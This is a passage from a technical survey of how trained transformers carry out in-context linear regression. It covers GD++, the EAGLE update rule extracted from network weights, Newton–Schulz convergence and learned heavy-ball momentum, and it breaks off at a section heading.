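| Two layers, inputs unchanged | Equal variances, symmetric matrices | Global minimizer: one step size per coordinate and layer |
| One layer looped | Restricted weights, very long prompts | Global minimizer: repeated steps with a matrix close to S⁻¹ |
| Any depth, inputs unchanged | Weight vectors with covariance S⁻¹ | Points with nearly zero gradient: multiples of S⁻¹ |
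| Any depth, inputs rewritten | Weight vectors with covariance S⁻¹ | Points with nearly zero gradient: multiples of S⁻¹, and inputs rewritten at each layer |

Experiments suggest that the critical points have low loss. Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer networks from random initial weights on prompts of 20 examples in five dimensions, with variances of 1, 1, 1, 1/4 and 1/16 along randomly rotated directions. In five runs with different rotations, every layer's matrix approached a multiple of S⁻¹, and the loss came close to zero. But training was constrained to keep the networks in the restricted form, so the experiment does not show that an unrestricted network would converge to it.

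### Rewriting the inputs: GD++

A stored matrix can correct only the unevenness that all prompts share. Von Oswald and colleagues trained on inputs with equal variance in every direction, so their prompts shared no unevenness. Their networks with several layers still did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. These networks changed the inputs as well as the targets, which corrected the unevenness that arises by chance in each prompt.

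The researchers called this method GD++. Write the inputs as the columns of a matrix X, so that XXᵀ is the Hessian multiplied by the number of examples. Each layer takes a gradient step as before and also replaces every input, including the query, according to

X ← (I − γXXᵀ)X

where γ is a learned number. A single attention head can do both. In the earlier construction, the value matrix discards the input part of each token. GD++ keeps that part, and the projection matrix multiplies it by −γ.

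This rewriting does not change the answer to the regression problem. If y = w·x and a symmetric, invertible matrix M turns every x, including the query, into Mx, then the weight vector M⁻¹w gives the same outputs and the same query prediction as before.

The update to X improves the conditioning of the curvature because it shrinks large singular values by a greater proportion than small ones. A singular value s of X becomes s(1 − γs²), so an eigenvalue λ of XXᵀ becomes λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.1, eigenvalues of 4 and 1 become 1.44 and 0.81, and the condition number κ falls from 4 to about 1.8. A second layer with the same γ would lower κ only to about 1.5, because the inputs are now smaller and the correction is weaker. Deeper networks therefore benefit from a separate γ for each layer.

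If γ is too large, the method fails. At γλ = 1, the factor 1 − γλ is zero, and the layer erases the inputs' component in the direction with eigenvalue λ. In networks trained on prompts with 25 examples in 10 dimensions, von Oswald and colleagues found a learned γ of 0.099. They calculated that this value brought κ close to 1 in many prompts, while values above 0.1 made κ grow very quickly. With 100 examples, which make the eigenvalues of XXᵀ larger, the learned γ was 0.029.

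The trained networks closely matched GD++. For a two-layer network that used the same weights twice, GD++ needed only one η and one γ, and averaging the network's weights with the constructed ones left the loss unchanged. For a five-layer network with separate weights, GD++ needed an η and a γ for each layer, or ten parameters in total. It then made almost the same predictions as the network, and both had a loss near zero. Averaging the weights raised the loss for this network, which the team attributed to scaling ambiguities between layers that their correction could not remove. The evidence for the five-layer network therefore comes more from its behaviour than from its weights. Early in training the networks resembled plain gradient descent, and later they came to resemble GD++ more.

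GD++ also appears in the theory. When Ahn and colleagues let layers rewrite the inputs, the points with nearly zero gradient combined a stored multiple of S⁻¹ with the GD++ transformation. Three-layer networks trained in this form approached that solution, and their gradient steps grew from layer to layer. Larger steps in later layers make sense because the inputs are better conditioned by then. The growth was less pronounced in the networks that could not rewrite their inputs.

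### Extracting a rule from the weights

The most detailed account of what these layers compute comes from a slightly more general task. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained linear attention networks to fill in the missing block of a matrix. In the block notation used earlier, the matrix is

(A C; B D)

The network receives A, B and C, with zeros in place of D, and must predict D. This is possible because the whole matrix has the same rank as A, so each row of (B D) is a linear combination of the rows of (A C), which means that some matrix W satisfies B = WA and D = WC. Linear regression is the special case in which A holds the example inputs as columns, B is a row of outputs, C is the query and D is a single unknown number.

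In the main experiments, A was an 18 × 18 block of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 10. The data were very uneven, with a condition number of about 1,000 for the matrix, or about a million when squared to give κ. Half of the training matrices also contained noise. The team trained separate networks under three sets of constraints:

- In the unconstrained case, every token could attend to all the visible data.
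- In the computation-limited case, queries and keys had only 5 dimensions, which makes each layer cheaper.
- In the distributed case, the columns of A and B were divided among several simulated machines, and each attention head could compare only the data on its own machine.

To find the algorithm, the researchers simplified the unconstrained network step by step and checked that its predictions were preserved. First they reduced eight attention heads per layer to one, which hardly affected the test error. The two matrix products that determine a head's output, query times key and value times projection, were both nearly diagonal. The researchers set all entries below a threshold to zero and rounded the rest to a few shared values. Including zero, this gave two values for the first product and three for the second, leaving three nonzero numbers per layer. These numbers followed a common pattern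 across layers, which left two constants, η and γ, and a scale ρ = 1/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A.

The result is a rule of two lines, which they call EAGLE:

A ← A − ηρ AAᵀA,  B ← B − ηρ BAᵀA

C ← C − γρ AAᵀC,  D ← D + γρ BAᵀC

(The networks store D with the opposite sign, as in the construction for one gradient step.) The first line evens out the singular values of A, just as GD++ does. It multiplies A and B on the right by the same matrix, so B = WA remains true. In the second line, the layer subtracts a term from C and adds W times that term to D, so D + WC never changes. Because D starts at zero, this sum always equals W times the initial C, which is the correct answer. D therefore equals the correct answer once C has shrunk to zero.

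Each layer multiplies C by I − γρAAᵀ. If all the singular values of A were equal and γ were 1, this matrix would be zero, and one layer would reduce C to zero. When the singular values are uneven, the parts of C in directions with small singular values barely shrink. The network updates the prediction in every layer while the conditioning of A improves. For regression, EAGLE is the same update as GD++. Lutz and colleagues chose a new name partly because they object to describing the network as a search for hidden parameters.

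They also ran the extracted rule alongside the trained networks and compared every entry of the matrix after each layer. The table gives the mean squared difference, in units of 0.0001, averaged over 10 training runs.

| Network | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2.36 | 5.27 | 3.70 | 2.16 |
| Distributed | 0.62 | 1.40 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
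| Computation-limited | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The largest difference is about 0.0005, while the squared entries of the input matrices average very roughly 0.1. This is stronger evidence than matching predictions alone. The rule describes the networks well but not perfectly. A shrinks from layer to layer, so a small absolute difference in a late layer can be a larger relative one. Fixing the ratio γ/η at 1.92 for all layers also changed the predictions by a mean squared amount of 0.00035, about a third of the trained network's own error of around 0.001.

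The constrained networks used variants of the same rule. In the distributed case, each machine conditioned its own part of A and B, and the machines shared only their updates to C and D. Training did not penalize communication, so the network could have learned to share everything. Well-conditioned parts can still form a badly conditioned whole if the machines' data cover some directions much more than others, and the proved number of rounds grows with this imbalance.

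In the computation-limited case, a layer with 5-dimensional queries and keys cannot condition all 18 dimensions at once, so it projects the data onto 5 directions and applies the rule there. The eigenvalues and entries of the learned projections resembled those of random projections, which numerical analysts use in a technique called sketching. The structure was less exact here, because the rule needs the same projection in two places and the learned versions differed by 28 percent after rescaling.

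### The Newton–Schulz iteration

The first line of the rule is closely related to the Newton–Schulz iteration. For the inverse of a matrix H, *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026) gives the classical form as

Z ← Z(2I − HZ)

A second form makes all the singular values of a matrix equal without changing the directions they belong to:

A ← ½(3I − AAᵀ)A

Lutz and colleagues obtain this form from EAGLE by setting η = 1/3 and γ = 1 and rescaling A after each layer so that its largest singular value is 1. The rescaling makes the behaviour easy to follow. With η = 1/3, a layer multiplies the largest singular value by 2/3. If t is the ratio of another singular value to the largest, the layer changes it to

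t(1 − t²/3) / (2/3) = 1.5t − 0.5t³

Suppose the ratio t starts at 0.1, which corresponds to κ = 100. Successive layers raise it to 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.998. While t is small, the cubic term hardly matters and each layer raises t by about half. Once t is close to 1, each layer reduces the gap e = 1 − t to about 1.5e², so the gap shrinks from 0.034 at the seventh value to 0.0017 and then 0.000004.

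The prediction improves on a similar schedule. With γ = 1, a layer multiplies the part of C in the weak direction by 1 − t². Of that part, 64 percent remains after five layers, 0.7 percent after eight, and about two parts in ten billion after ten. Plain gradient descent with the best fixed step size would still have 82 percent of its error after ten steps. Together, the network's updates apply the inverse of the Hessian to the query without forming that inverse explicitly.

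Lutz and colleagues proved that, with these constants, the number of layers needed for an error of ε is

O(log κ + log log(1/ε))

The log κ term comes from the slow first phase. If the smallest ratio is ten times smaller, so that κ is a hundred times larger, this phase takes about six more layers. The log log(1/ε) term comes from the fast phase, in which each additional layer roughly doubles the number of correct digits. The explicit layer count in the paper's proof, with a leading term of 0.6 ln κ, is too low because a layer can reduce κ by a factor of at most 2.25, but this error doesn't affect the order of the bound.

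Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) had already proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that GD++ achieves the same bound with suitable settings. Their theorem shows what a linear transformer can do, but does not show whether training finds those settings.

### How far the proof covers trained networks

Lutz and colleagues' proof uses η = 1/3 and γ = 1, but the trained networks had values of about 1 and 1.9. The difference matters because the proof relies on the singular values keeping their order, which it guarantees only for η up to 1/3. The fast final phase in the proof requires η to be exactly 1/3.

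With η = 1, the order of the singular values can reverse. If ρ = 1, for example, 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.17 and 0.27. A singular value of exactly 1 becomes 0, and the layer loses that direction.

The trained networks avoid the worst of this because they use a different ρ from the theorem's. The theorem scales each step by the norm of the current prompt's matrix, but a trained network has to store the scale in its weights, and the stored values matched the largest norm in a training batch of 1,024 prompts. Most prompts have a smaller norm, so their effective constants are smaller too. A prompt whose norm is 58 percent of the maximum has an effective η of 1/3, as in the theorem, but an effective γ of 0.63 instead of 1. At the maximum norm, the effective γ is 1.9, just below 2, the limit beyond which gradient steps diverge. The researchers also saw occasional spikes in the training loss, which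 they attributed to matrices with unusually large norms.

The bound therefore applies to an idealized version of the rule. It does not show that a trained network converges quadratically, or that the number of layers it needs grows only with log κ. The claim about trained networks rests instead on measurements, in which A became better conditioned from layer to layer and the intermediate states followed the extracted rule. A network with a few layers may gain little from a fast final phase, since outer training minimizes average error at a fixed depth.

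Tests of the standalone algorithm do not close the gap. On small problems, Lutz and colleagues multiplied both constants by a common factor between 0.2 and 2, and the best accuracy within 200 iterations changed little. But this range raises 1/3 to at most 2/3, and a small transformer has far fewer than 200 layers. The standalone algorithm also estimates each matrix's norm in a separate calculation that the networks do not perform.

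### Preconditioning with softmax attention

The networks so far in this section had linear attention. In *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, an overlapping team (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) found that networks with softmax attention also learn to improve the conditioning, but in a different way. They trained attention-only networks on systems of 15 linear equations in 15 unknowns. The networks again received inputs, outputs and a query, and the training loss was the squared error of the prediction. In the trained network, the median κ fell from about 3,000 at the input to below 10 at the best layer.

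GD++ changes the coordinates of each input, so the relation between inputs and outputs changes too. The softmax networks instead mixed the examples. A layer adds a weighted sum of the inputs to each input, and mixes the outputs in the same way. If y = w·x holds for every example, it also holds for the mixtures, so the solution w stays the same.

Mixing helps when examples overlap. Take two inputs of length 1 whose dot product is −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. The matrix of their dot products has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, so κ = 9. Adding half of each example to the other makes both eigenvalues 0.45, which reduces κ to 1. Softmax attention can select suitable examples to add because a negative factor on the scores puts the most weight on those that point away from the current one. With a positive factor, a layer can subtract similar examples instead. About 80 percent of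 the trained layers had one of these two sign patterns and a moderate step size. In the median such layer, κ fell for 95.5 percent of the test problems.

Two numbers per layer, one for the attention scores and one for the size of the update, were enough to describe the network. Replacing all the learned matrices with this simplified form gave predictions that agreed closely with the original network's (R² above 0.98). The mean squared error changed by 0.0064, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

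These networks differed from standard softmax transformers, however. To make the computation easier to read, the team applied a random rotation before the attention in every layer and reversed it afterwards, during both training and analysis. This makes a network less likely to rely on particular coordinates and more likely to learn simple, uniform rules like those the team found. A standard softmax transformer might learn rules that are less simple and uniform.

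Lutz and colleagues turned the mixing into a preconditioner called RAPID, which needs no transformer and has no learned parts. RAPID rotates a matrix at random, then finds the smallest off-diagonal entry in each row and adds a small multiple of the row corresponding to that entry. It lowered κ on all 31 matrices they took from a public collection of real problems, at every number of steps they tried. But it takes many more steps than a transformer has layers. On synthetic matrices of size 2,048 with κ = 10,000, 100 steps lowered κ to between about 2,800 and 5,700, depending on how the eigenvalues were spread, and 500 steps lowered it by about 99 percent.

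## Identifying the algorithm from its convergence rate

Reading an update rule from the weights worked for linear attention networks with a few layers, but it is much harder for a 12-layer softmax transformer with millions of parameters. Researchers have instead treated each layer as one iteration of an unknown algorithm, read a prediction from the network after every layer, and compared the resulting error curve with those of known algorithms.

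### Three rates

Suppose an iterative method has to reduce the error on a least-squares problem to a fraction ε of its starting value. The number of steps it needs grows in proportion to

- κ log(1/ε) for gradient descent with a fixed step size,
- √κ log(1/ε) for the best method that uses only gradients,
- log κ + log log(1/ε) for Newton-type methods, which approximate the inverse of the Hessian.

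The Chebyshev step sizes mentioned earlier reach the second rate, as does conjugate gradient, which chooses each direction and step size from the gradients it has computed so far. The Newton–Schulz iteration reaches the third. At κ = 100, reducing the error by a factor of a million takes 691 steps at the first rate, 73 at the second and 10 at the third. The table gives the worst-case share of the error remaining at intermediate steps, with the best settings for each method.

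| Steps | Gradient descent | Best gradient-only method | Newton–Schulz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 84% | 85% |
| 6 | 89% | 55% | 28% |
| 9 | 84% | 32% | 0.004% |
| 12 | 79% | 18% | effectively 0 |

The last column follows from the first. A gradient step multiplies the error by I − ηH, and each Newton–Schulz iteration squares the matrix that multiplies the error. If Newton–Schulz starts from ηI, its estimate after k iterations exactly matches that of 2ᵏ gradient steps. It therefore needs 10 iterations where gradient descent needs 691 steps, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 is the first power of two above 691. The two faster methods are still about equal after three steps, so we cannot tell which of them a very shallow network resembles.

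### What gradient-only methods cannot do

If a method starts from zero and moves only along combinations of the gradients it has computed, each step can multiply the error by H at most one more time, because the gradient is H(w − w*). After k steps, the error along a direction of curvature λ is multiplied by p(λ), where p is a polynomial of degree at most k with p(0) = 1. For gradient descent with a fixed step size η, p(λ) = (1 − ηλ)ᵏ. Momentum and varying step sizes change the coefficients of p but not its maximum degree.

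For an algorithm to solve every problem with curvatures between 1 and 100, p must be close to zero over that whole range and still equal 1 at zero. A polynomial of low degree cannot drop so sharply. Chebyshev polynomials drop as sharply as the degree allows, and they give the middle column of the table. With 12 steps, every choice of coefficients leaves at least 18 percent of the error on at least one of these problems. If a 12-layer network leaves less than that on all of them, it cannot be running any algorithm, known or unknown, that computes one gradient per layer on the original data, whatever the step sizes or momentum terms.

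The bound applies to the worst problem in the range, so a low average error does not violate it. The bound also weakens in low dimensions, because conjugate gradient solves a d-dimensional problem exactly in d steps. It still holds for 12 layers and 20 dimensions.

The bound also shows why accuracy can clearly separate the classes of algorithm only on badly conditioned prompts. On an easy prompt, with 40 examples in 20 dimensions and equal variances, κ is around 30, and 12 steps of the best gradient-only method leave at most 2.4 percent of the error, or 0.06 percent of the squared error. The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained had about the same squared error on such prompts, 0.0006.

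### Why depth can count for more

A network can exceed the bound by rewriting its inputs. In the basic construction, linear attention layers change only the targets, and L layers give a polynomial of degree L in the data's second-moment matrix, XXᵀ/N, which is the Hessian for least squares. If a layer also rewrites the inputs, the next layer works with a new second-moment matrix that is a polynomial in the old one. The GD++ update turns each eigenvalue λ of XXᵀ into λ(1 − γλ)², which has degree 3. The degree is 9 after two layers and 27 after three, so it grows exponentially with depth, as in the Newton–Schulz iteration.

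In *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) turned this into theorems about how many layers a network needs. The number must grow at least in proportion to √κ if the layers leave the inputs unchanged, and to log κ if they can change them. With fewer layers, any choice of weights leaves an error that is a sizeable fraction of the correct answer on some problem in the range. These bounds are nearly tight, because Chebyshev iteration matches the first and a Newton-type construction matches the second. The theorems cover linear attention and ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero.

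The proof compares the same problem at different scales. Multiplying all the example inputs and outputs by the same factor does not change the correct answer. The output of a linear attention network, however, is a polynomial in that factor and equals zero when the factor is zero. The polynomial's degree limits the range of factors over which it can stay close to the correct answer. In these theorems, κ is therefore the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature across all prompts, and it can be large even if every prompt is well conditioned. In Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments, each prompt came from a distribution with equal variance in every direction, but the variance differed between prompts. The networks needed more layers when the range of variances widened from a factor of 2 to factors of 4 and 8.

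Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analysed how linear attention networks train when they leave the inputs unchanged and use the same weights in every layer. They wrote the network's prediction as an explicit polynomial whose degree depends on the number of layers L. On data with equal variances, a network trained from zero weights learns to perform L steps of gradient descent with the best fixed step size. The losses of networks they trained in 32 dimensions matched this result.

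Their analysis also shows that a convergence test with very long prompts needs data whose covariance changes from prompt to prompt. If every prompt has the same covariance, one layer with a stored preconditioner already reaches the lowest possible error, so further layers can't reduce it.

### A 12-layer transformer and Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the best-known use of the method in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They repeated the setup of Garg and colleagues with the same 12-layer transformer. They then froze the trained network and fitted a new linear readout to each layer to get a prediction from every layer.

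They compared these predictions with those of known algorithms in two ways. First, they collected each method's errors at all positions in a prompt into a vector and computed the cosine similarity between the two methods' vectors. Second, they fitted a weight vector to each method's predictions on many new queries and computed the cosine similarity between the weight vectors. For every layer, they then looked for the number of iterations of each algorithm that gave the highest similarity.

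Between layer 3 and layer 9, the best-matching number of Newton–Schulz iterations rose from 2 to 20, or about three per layer. The matching number of gradient descent steps rose much faster, from about 50 at layer 6 to several hundred at layer 8, so some layers each made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. After layer 9, the best-matching number of Newton–Schulz iterations stopped rising because both the network and the Newton–Schulz iteration had nearly reached the least-squares solution.

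The figure of three iterations per layer depends on the baseline. Fu and colleagues started the iteration from a multiple of XᵀX rather than a multiple of the identity, which effectively squares κ at the start. At κ = 100, a millionfold reduction then takes at least 17 iterations, compared with 10 from the best multiple of the identity. A faster baseline would have given fewer iterations per layer, but the number of matching gradient steps would still have grown exponentially.

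The experiment on badly conditioned data gives stronger evidence. Ten directions had variance 100 and ten had variance 1, and the team rotated them at random for each prompt, so no stored preconditioner could suit every prompt. The last layers again matched about 21 Newton–Schulz iterations. Gradient descent needed around 2,000 steps to converge, so a 12-layer network that takes one plain gradient step per layer could not come close to converging.

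This rules out gradient descent with a fixed step size, but the lower bound concerns the best gradient-only method. On data with equal variances, Fu and colleagues also tried conjugate gradient and found that it progressed more slowly than the transformer. BFGS, which estimates the inverse Hessian from successive gradients, matched the transformer's progress across layers, as the Newton–Schulz iteration did. They therefore claim only that transformers approximately implement "some second-order method".

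The BFGS result complicates the argument because BFGS uses only gradients and obeys the same lower bound until the number of steps reaches the dimension. A network could therefore resemble BFGS and still be in the gradient-only class. To be outside it, the network would have to make more progress per layer than one gradient allows. The most direct test would compare the network's largest error on badly conditioned prompts with the Chebyshev limit for its depth.

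Networks with one head per layer or with 24 layers also converged faster than gradient descent, as did networks trained on noisy outputs or on the outputs of small random neural networks. On 20-dimensional problems, a network with one head per layer came close to least squares when its token vectors had 32 or 64 dimensions, but not when they had fewer.

Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can run k Newton–Schulz iterations in k + 8 layers, using three layers to set up the calculation and five to read out the answer. The trained network cannot be using this construction, because its 12 layers would allow only four iterations. The proof shows that the architecture can express a Newton-type method, but only the measurements are evidence of what training produced.

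### Shallower networks

*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave a more compact construction that runs T iterations in T + 3 linear attention layers. It needs token vectors about four times as wide as the data because the network has to store its working matrices, whereas gradient descent needs no extra storage.

They then trained separate linear attention networks with one to six layers, on 50 examples in 10 dimensions, and compared each network's output with that of a Newton-type method after as many iterations as the network had layers. The comparison included a third-order version of the Newton–Schulz iteration, which cubes the relative error at each step instead of squaring it. The trained networks fell between the second-order and third-order methods.

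A count of the highest powers of the matrix that each method can form offers an explanation.

| Layers or iterations | Second-order method | Linear attention | Third-order method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 17 |
| 3 | 15 | 27 | 53 |

A higher power gives a better method only if the coefficients are also right, but the order agrees with the measurements. The comparison is effectively limited to four layers, however, because deeper networks did hardly any better, which Giannou and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training deep linear attention networks.

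They extended the question to logistic regression, where the Hessian changes with the weights, so each step of Newton's method requires a new matrix inverse. Their construction uses at least 11 layers for one such step, but a trained transformer came close to the Newton solution in a few layers. Because they had trained it to output that solution, the result shows that a transformer can learn an efficient approximation, but it is weaker evidence about what a transformer would learn from labels alone.

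Von Oswald and colleagues trained a six-layer linear attention network to predict dynamical systems. Its weights were so regular that a formula with 16 parameters could replace the 3,200 in each head of each layer. The formula reached the same loss as the network, and interpolating between the two sets of weights barely changed the loss. Such a short description severely limits what the network can be doing, but the researchers found the formula too convoluted to connect exactly with an algorithm they could name.

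They instead used two probes on each layer's activations. One predicted the next observation, and the other predicted the current observation multiplied by a regularized inverse of the Hessian, a quantity that a preconditioned method needs. Both probes were more accurate in deeper layers, so the network appears to reduce the inner objective and improve the conditioning at the same time.

The same team designed an optimizer that builds up the preconditioned observation over its layers, then makes its prediction with one gradient step. They tuned k steps of this optimizer for the lowest error, and its error closely matched that of networks with k linear attention layers. It also closely matched the error of standard softmax transformers with three and seven layers, at nearly every context length. Because the team did not fit the optimizer to any transformer, this agreement is stronger evidence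 than a fitted match would be.

But Giannou and colleagues point out that this optimizer approximates the inverse with a Neumann series, which has the form

H⁻¹ = η [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …]

Each step adds one more power, so the method converges linearly. Some transformers therefore match a linearly convergent method for up to seven layers, while others match a quadratically convergent one for most of their twelve layers. These findings do not contradict each other outright, because the tasks and methods of comparison differ. Methods with different convergence rates can also produce similar errors over a few steps if their settings are well tuned.

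### Were "gradient descent" and "Newton" rival findings?

Fu and colleagues presented their account as an alternative to gradient descent. By then, however, the version of gradient descent found in trained networks with several layers was GD++. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that GD++ can converge at a Newton-type rate, which they said could plausibly explain the match with Newton's method. Fu and colleagues cite that result as support for their own claim. The first line of EAGLE is also close to the Newton–Schulz iteration.

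The two names largely describe the same calculation in different coordinates. Each layer of GD++ takes a gradient step on the inputs as transformed by the previous layers, and relative to the original inputs, the layers together behave like a Newton-type method. The naming is just as loose for a single layer. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023) calls the best single attention layer on very long prompts a "Newton step" because its matrix approaches the inverse of the Hessian. Ahn and colleagues call the same kind of layer preconditioned gradient descent.

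Apart from the names, there is still a substantive question of whether each layer adds one to the polynomial's degree or multiplies it. The behaviour on badly conditioned prompts is evidence that the 12-layer softmax transformer does not take one plain gradient step per layer. It does not show that the transformer uses GD++, whose theory covers linear attention. Softmax networks can also improve the conditioning by mixing examples, and different mechanisms could give similar rates.

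### What a matching curve leaves open

One weakness is that the readouts are fitted. A linear readout shared by all prompts cannot solve a new regression problem by itself, but it can rescale a layer's partial result or combine quantities that the network combines only later. The curve therefore shows how much information about the answer is linearly available at each depth, but the readout's prediction need not be the network's current estimate. Giannou and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate network for each depth, but a network trained with three layers may not work like the first three layers of a deeper one.

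High similarity is also weak evidence on its own, because all successful methods converge to the same answer. At the last layer of Fu and colleagues' transformer, the similarity of errors was 0.994 both with Newton–Schulz and with conjugate gradient after 40 steps. For the fitted weight vectors, gradient descent scored higher than Newton–Schulz (0.978 against 0.974). The evidence for a Newton-type method comes from how the best match changes from layer to layer, not from the similarity scores.

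Their control experiment shows that two different algorithms can have similar errors. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time, on the same regression task, and its error was similar to that of five Newton–Schulz iterations. But the LSTM fitted recent examples better than early ones, while five Newton–Schulz iterations fitted both equally well. The LSTM's predictions were closer to those of online gradient descent, which updates the weights after each new example, and they did not improve from one layer to the next.

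The loss can rise at some layer even when a transformer is running a genuine optimizer with well-chosen steps. In the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 100, a step of size 1 followed by one of size 0.01 reaches the minimum exactly, but the first step makes the error in the steep direction 99 times as large. Gatmiry and colleagues proved a general version for linear attention networks that leave the inputs unchanged, where the loss can fall at every layer for every covariance only if all layers have the same weights.

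Averaging over prompts with different condition numbers also distorts the curve. The prompts that converge slowest increasingly dominate the average, which flattens gradient descent's straight line on a logarithmic plot. Fu and colleagues describe gradient descent as sublinear in their plots, although its rate on each problem is linear.

The hardest limitation to remove is that the convergence curve is short. Distinguishing log log(1/ε) from log(1/ε) requires following the error down through many orders of magnitude, but the fast convergence that Fu and colleagues report for prompts with more examples than dimensions runs only from layer 3 to layer 8. They suggest that later layers improve more slowly because outer training barely rewards carrying out the algorithm precisely once the error is very small.

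## Step sizes, momentum and other update rules that training finds

An error curve alone cannot identify an inner optimizer's update rule, but researchers have written down the rule for some small networks. The rule depends on what the architecture lets each step read and compute, and on how the training prompts differ from one another.

### One layer used repeatedly

Gatmiry and colleagues studied looped linear attention networks that leave the inputs unchanged and take a gradient step with the same stored preconditioner A on every pass. They proved that A is near the inverse covariance at the global minimum of the outer loss, but this result does not establish that training reaches the minimum. For inputs with equal variance in every direction, they proved that gradient flow comes close to it, even though the outer loss is not convex. The gradient of the outer loss stays large as long as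 the loss is large, so training cannot stall on a plateau. This proof also requires very long prompts.

In experiments with 10-dimensional inputs, one layer used L times reached roughly the same loss as L layers with separate weights. Networks trained with two or five passes through the repeated layer also kept improving when run for many more passes.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose A is just a step size η. After L passes, a direction of curvature λ contributes (1 − ηλ)²ᴸ to the outer loss, which is lowest when the average of λ(1 − ηλ)²ᴸ⁻¹ over all curvatures is zero. For n Gaussian examples in d dimensions, with both numbers large and n greater than d, the curvatures weighted by λ lie symmetrically around 1 + d/n. The average is therefore zero at

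η = n/(n + d)

whatever the value of L. A network trained with two passes learns the step size that is also best for fifty. If n is close to d, however, ηλ comes close to 2 in the steepest direction, and beyond 2 the steps diverge. This fits what von Oswald and colleagues saw when they repeated a layer trained on 10 examples in 10 dimensions, which diverged until they scaled it down.

A fixed step is still a restriction. *Scheduling Recursive Reasoning in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that a standard loop adds its learned change at full strength on every pass, and examines whether adapting the scale from pass to pass makes the loop more efficient. Using the previous step can also speed up progress, but a loop of this restricted kind doesn't store that step.

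### Momentum in a chain of thought

The heavy-ball method, the classic form of momentum, adds part of the previous step to each gradient step:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − αₜ∇L(wₜ) + βₜ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

In a flat direction, successive gradients point the same way, so momentum makes the steps grow. With a momentum coefficient of β = 1/2, they approach twice the size of the gradient step alone. In a steep direction, where plain gradient descent overshoots and turns back, the part carried over from the previous step opposes the new gradient step and reduces the oscillation.

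The damping from momentum allows larger steps. With two Gaussian examples per dimension and many dimensions, the best heavy-ball method starts with step size α = 2/3 and momentum β = 0. Its second step uses α = 6/7 and β = 2/7, and later steps approach α = 1 and β = 1/2. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 1 would diverge on these prompts because their largest curvature is about 2.9. The table gives the average share of the squared error that remains.

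| Steps | Gradient descent, best fixed step | Heavy-ball, best coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 19% | 14% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 2.7% | 0.2% |

Momentum needs a record of earlier estimates, and a network that writes out its successive estimates in a chain of thought has one. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* introduced a suitable task, in which the network outputs the weight vector w instead of answering a query. The prompt ends with a token holding an initial estimate of zero. A single linear attention layer computes the next estimate, appends it as a new token, and runs again on the longer sequence. The layer learns to perform gradient descent when it is trained on the iterates of gradient descent.

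Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, added a second stage of training. In the first stage, the network sees the examples and the iterates that gradient descent has produced so far, and learns to predict the next one. In the second stage there is no teacher. The network continues from its own estimates, and the outer loss is their squared distance from the true weight vector w*, averaged over all T steps:

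(1/2T) Σ ‖wₜ − w*‖²

Neither stage includes any heavy-ball iterates. But the second loss counts every step, so a network can lower it by approaching w* sooner.

Cai and Cao tested this with 32 examples in 16 dimensions and 24 examples in 12 dimensions, using 24 steps and a teacher with a step size of 0.5. After both training stages, the network's error closely followed that of a heavy-ball method with well-tuned coefficients for each step. After the first stage alone, it followed that of gradient descent. It also stayed near that of gradient descent when the tokens carried no step numbers, which the layer needs to distinguish the previous estimate from older ones. Training with the second stage alone failed because the gradients became infinite or undefined, and a smaller learning rate only delayed this.

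Whether momentum helps also depends on the number of examples relative to dimensions. The earlier paper assumed far more examples than dimensions, which makes all curvatures nearly equal and gives momentum no advantage. Cai and Cao instead kept the number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions.

They also proved a version of the result for gradient flow from specially structured initial weights, with one block frozen. The proof compares the network's step t + 1 with heavy-ball step t, and covers only the second half of the steps. The network lags by one step because the same layer computes every estimate. By attending to earlier estimates, the layer can adjust most coefficients of its error polynomial separately at each step, but not the one on the highest power. That coefficient shrinks over the steps, so the network approaches the best method that takes one fewer step.

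The proof needs enormous problems. Let ε be the squared difference between the two methods as a fraction of heavy-ball's remaining error. Up to an unspecified constant, n and d must both be at least

exp(log⁴(1/ε))

The formula gives a dimension d of about 1.6 trillion for ε = 0.1 and about 10¹⁹⁵ for ε = 0.01. For ε = 0.5 it gives only 1.3, and Cai and Cao note that this level of agreement is enough to give the network heavy-ball's faster rate. The number of steps the theorem allows scales with the fourth root of log d, so doubling the steps requires raising d to the sixteenth power. The theorem therefore does not cover the close match measured at 12 and 16 dimensions.

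Unlike ordinary training on the next value, the second stage supplies the true weight vector at every step. The result shows that a network can improve on the algorithm it was taught, but it is weak evidence that language models learn momentum. Cai and Cao warn against treating their two stages as a model of how language models are trained.

### Adapting to noise

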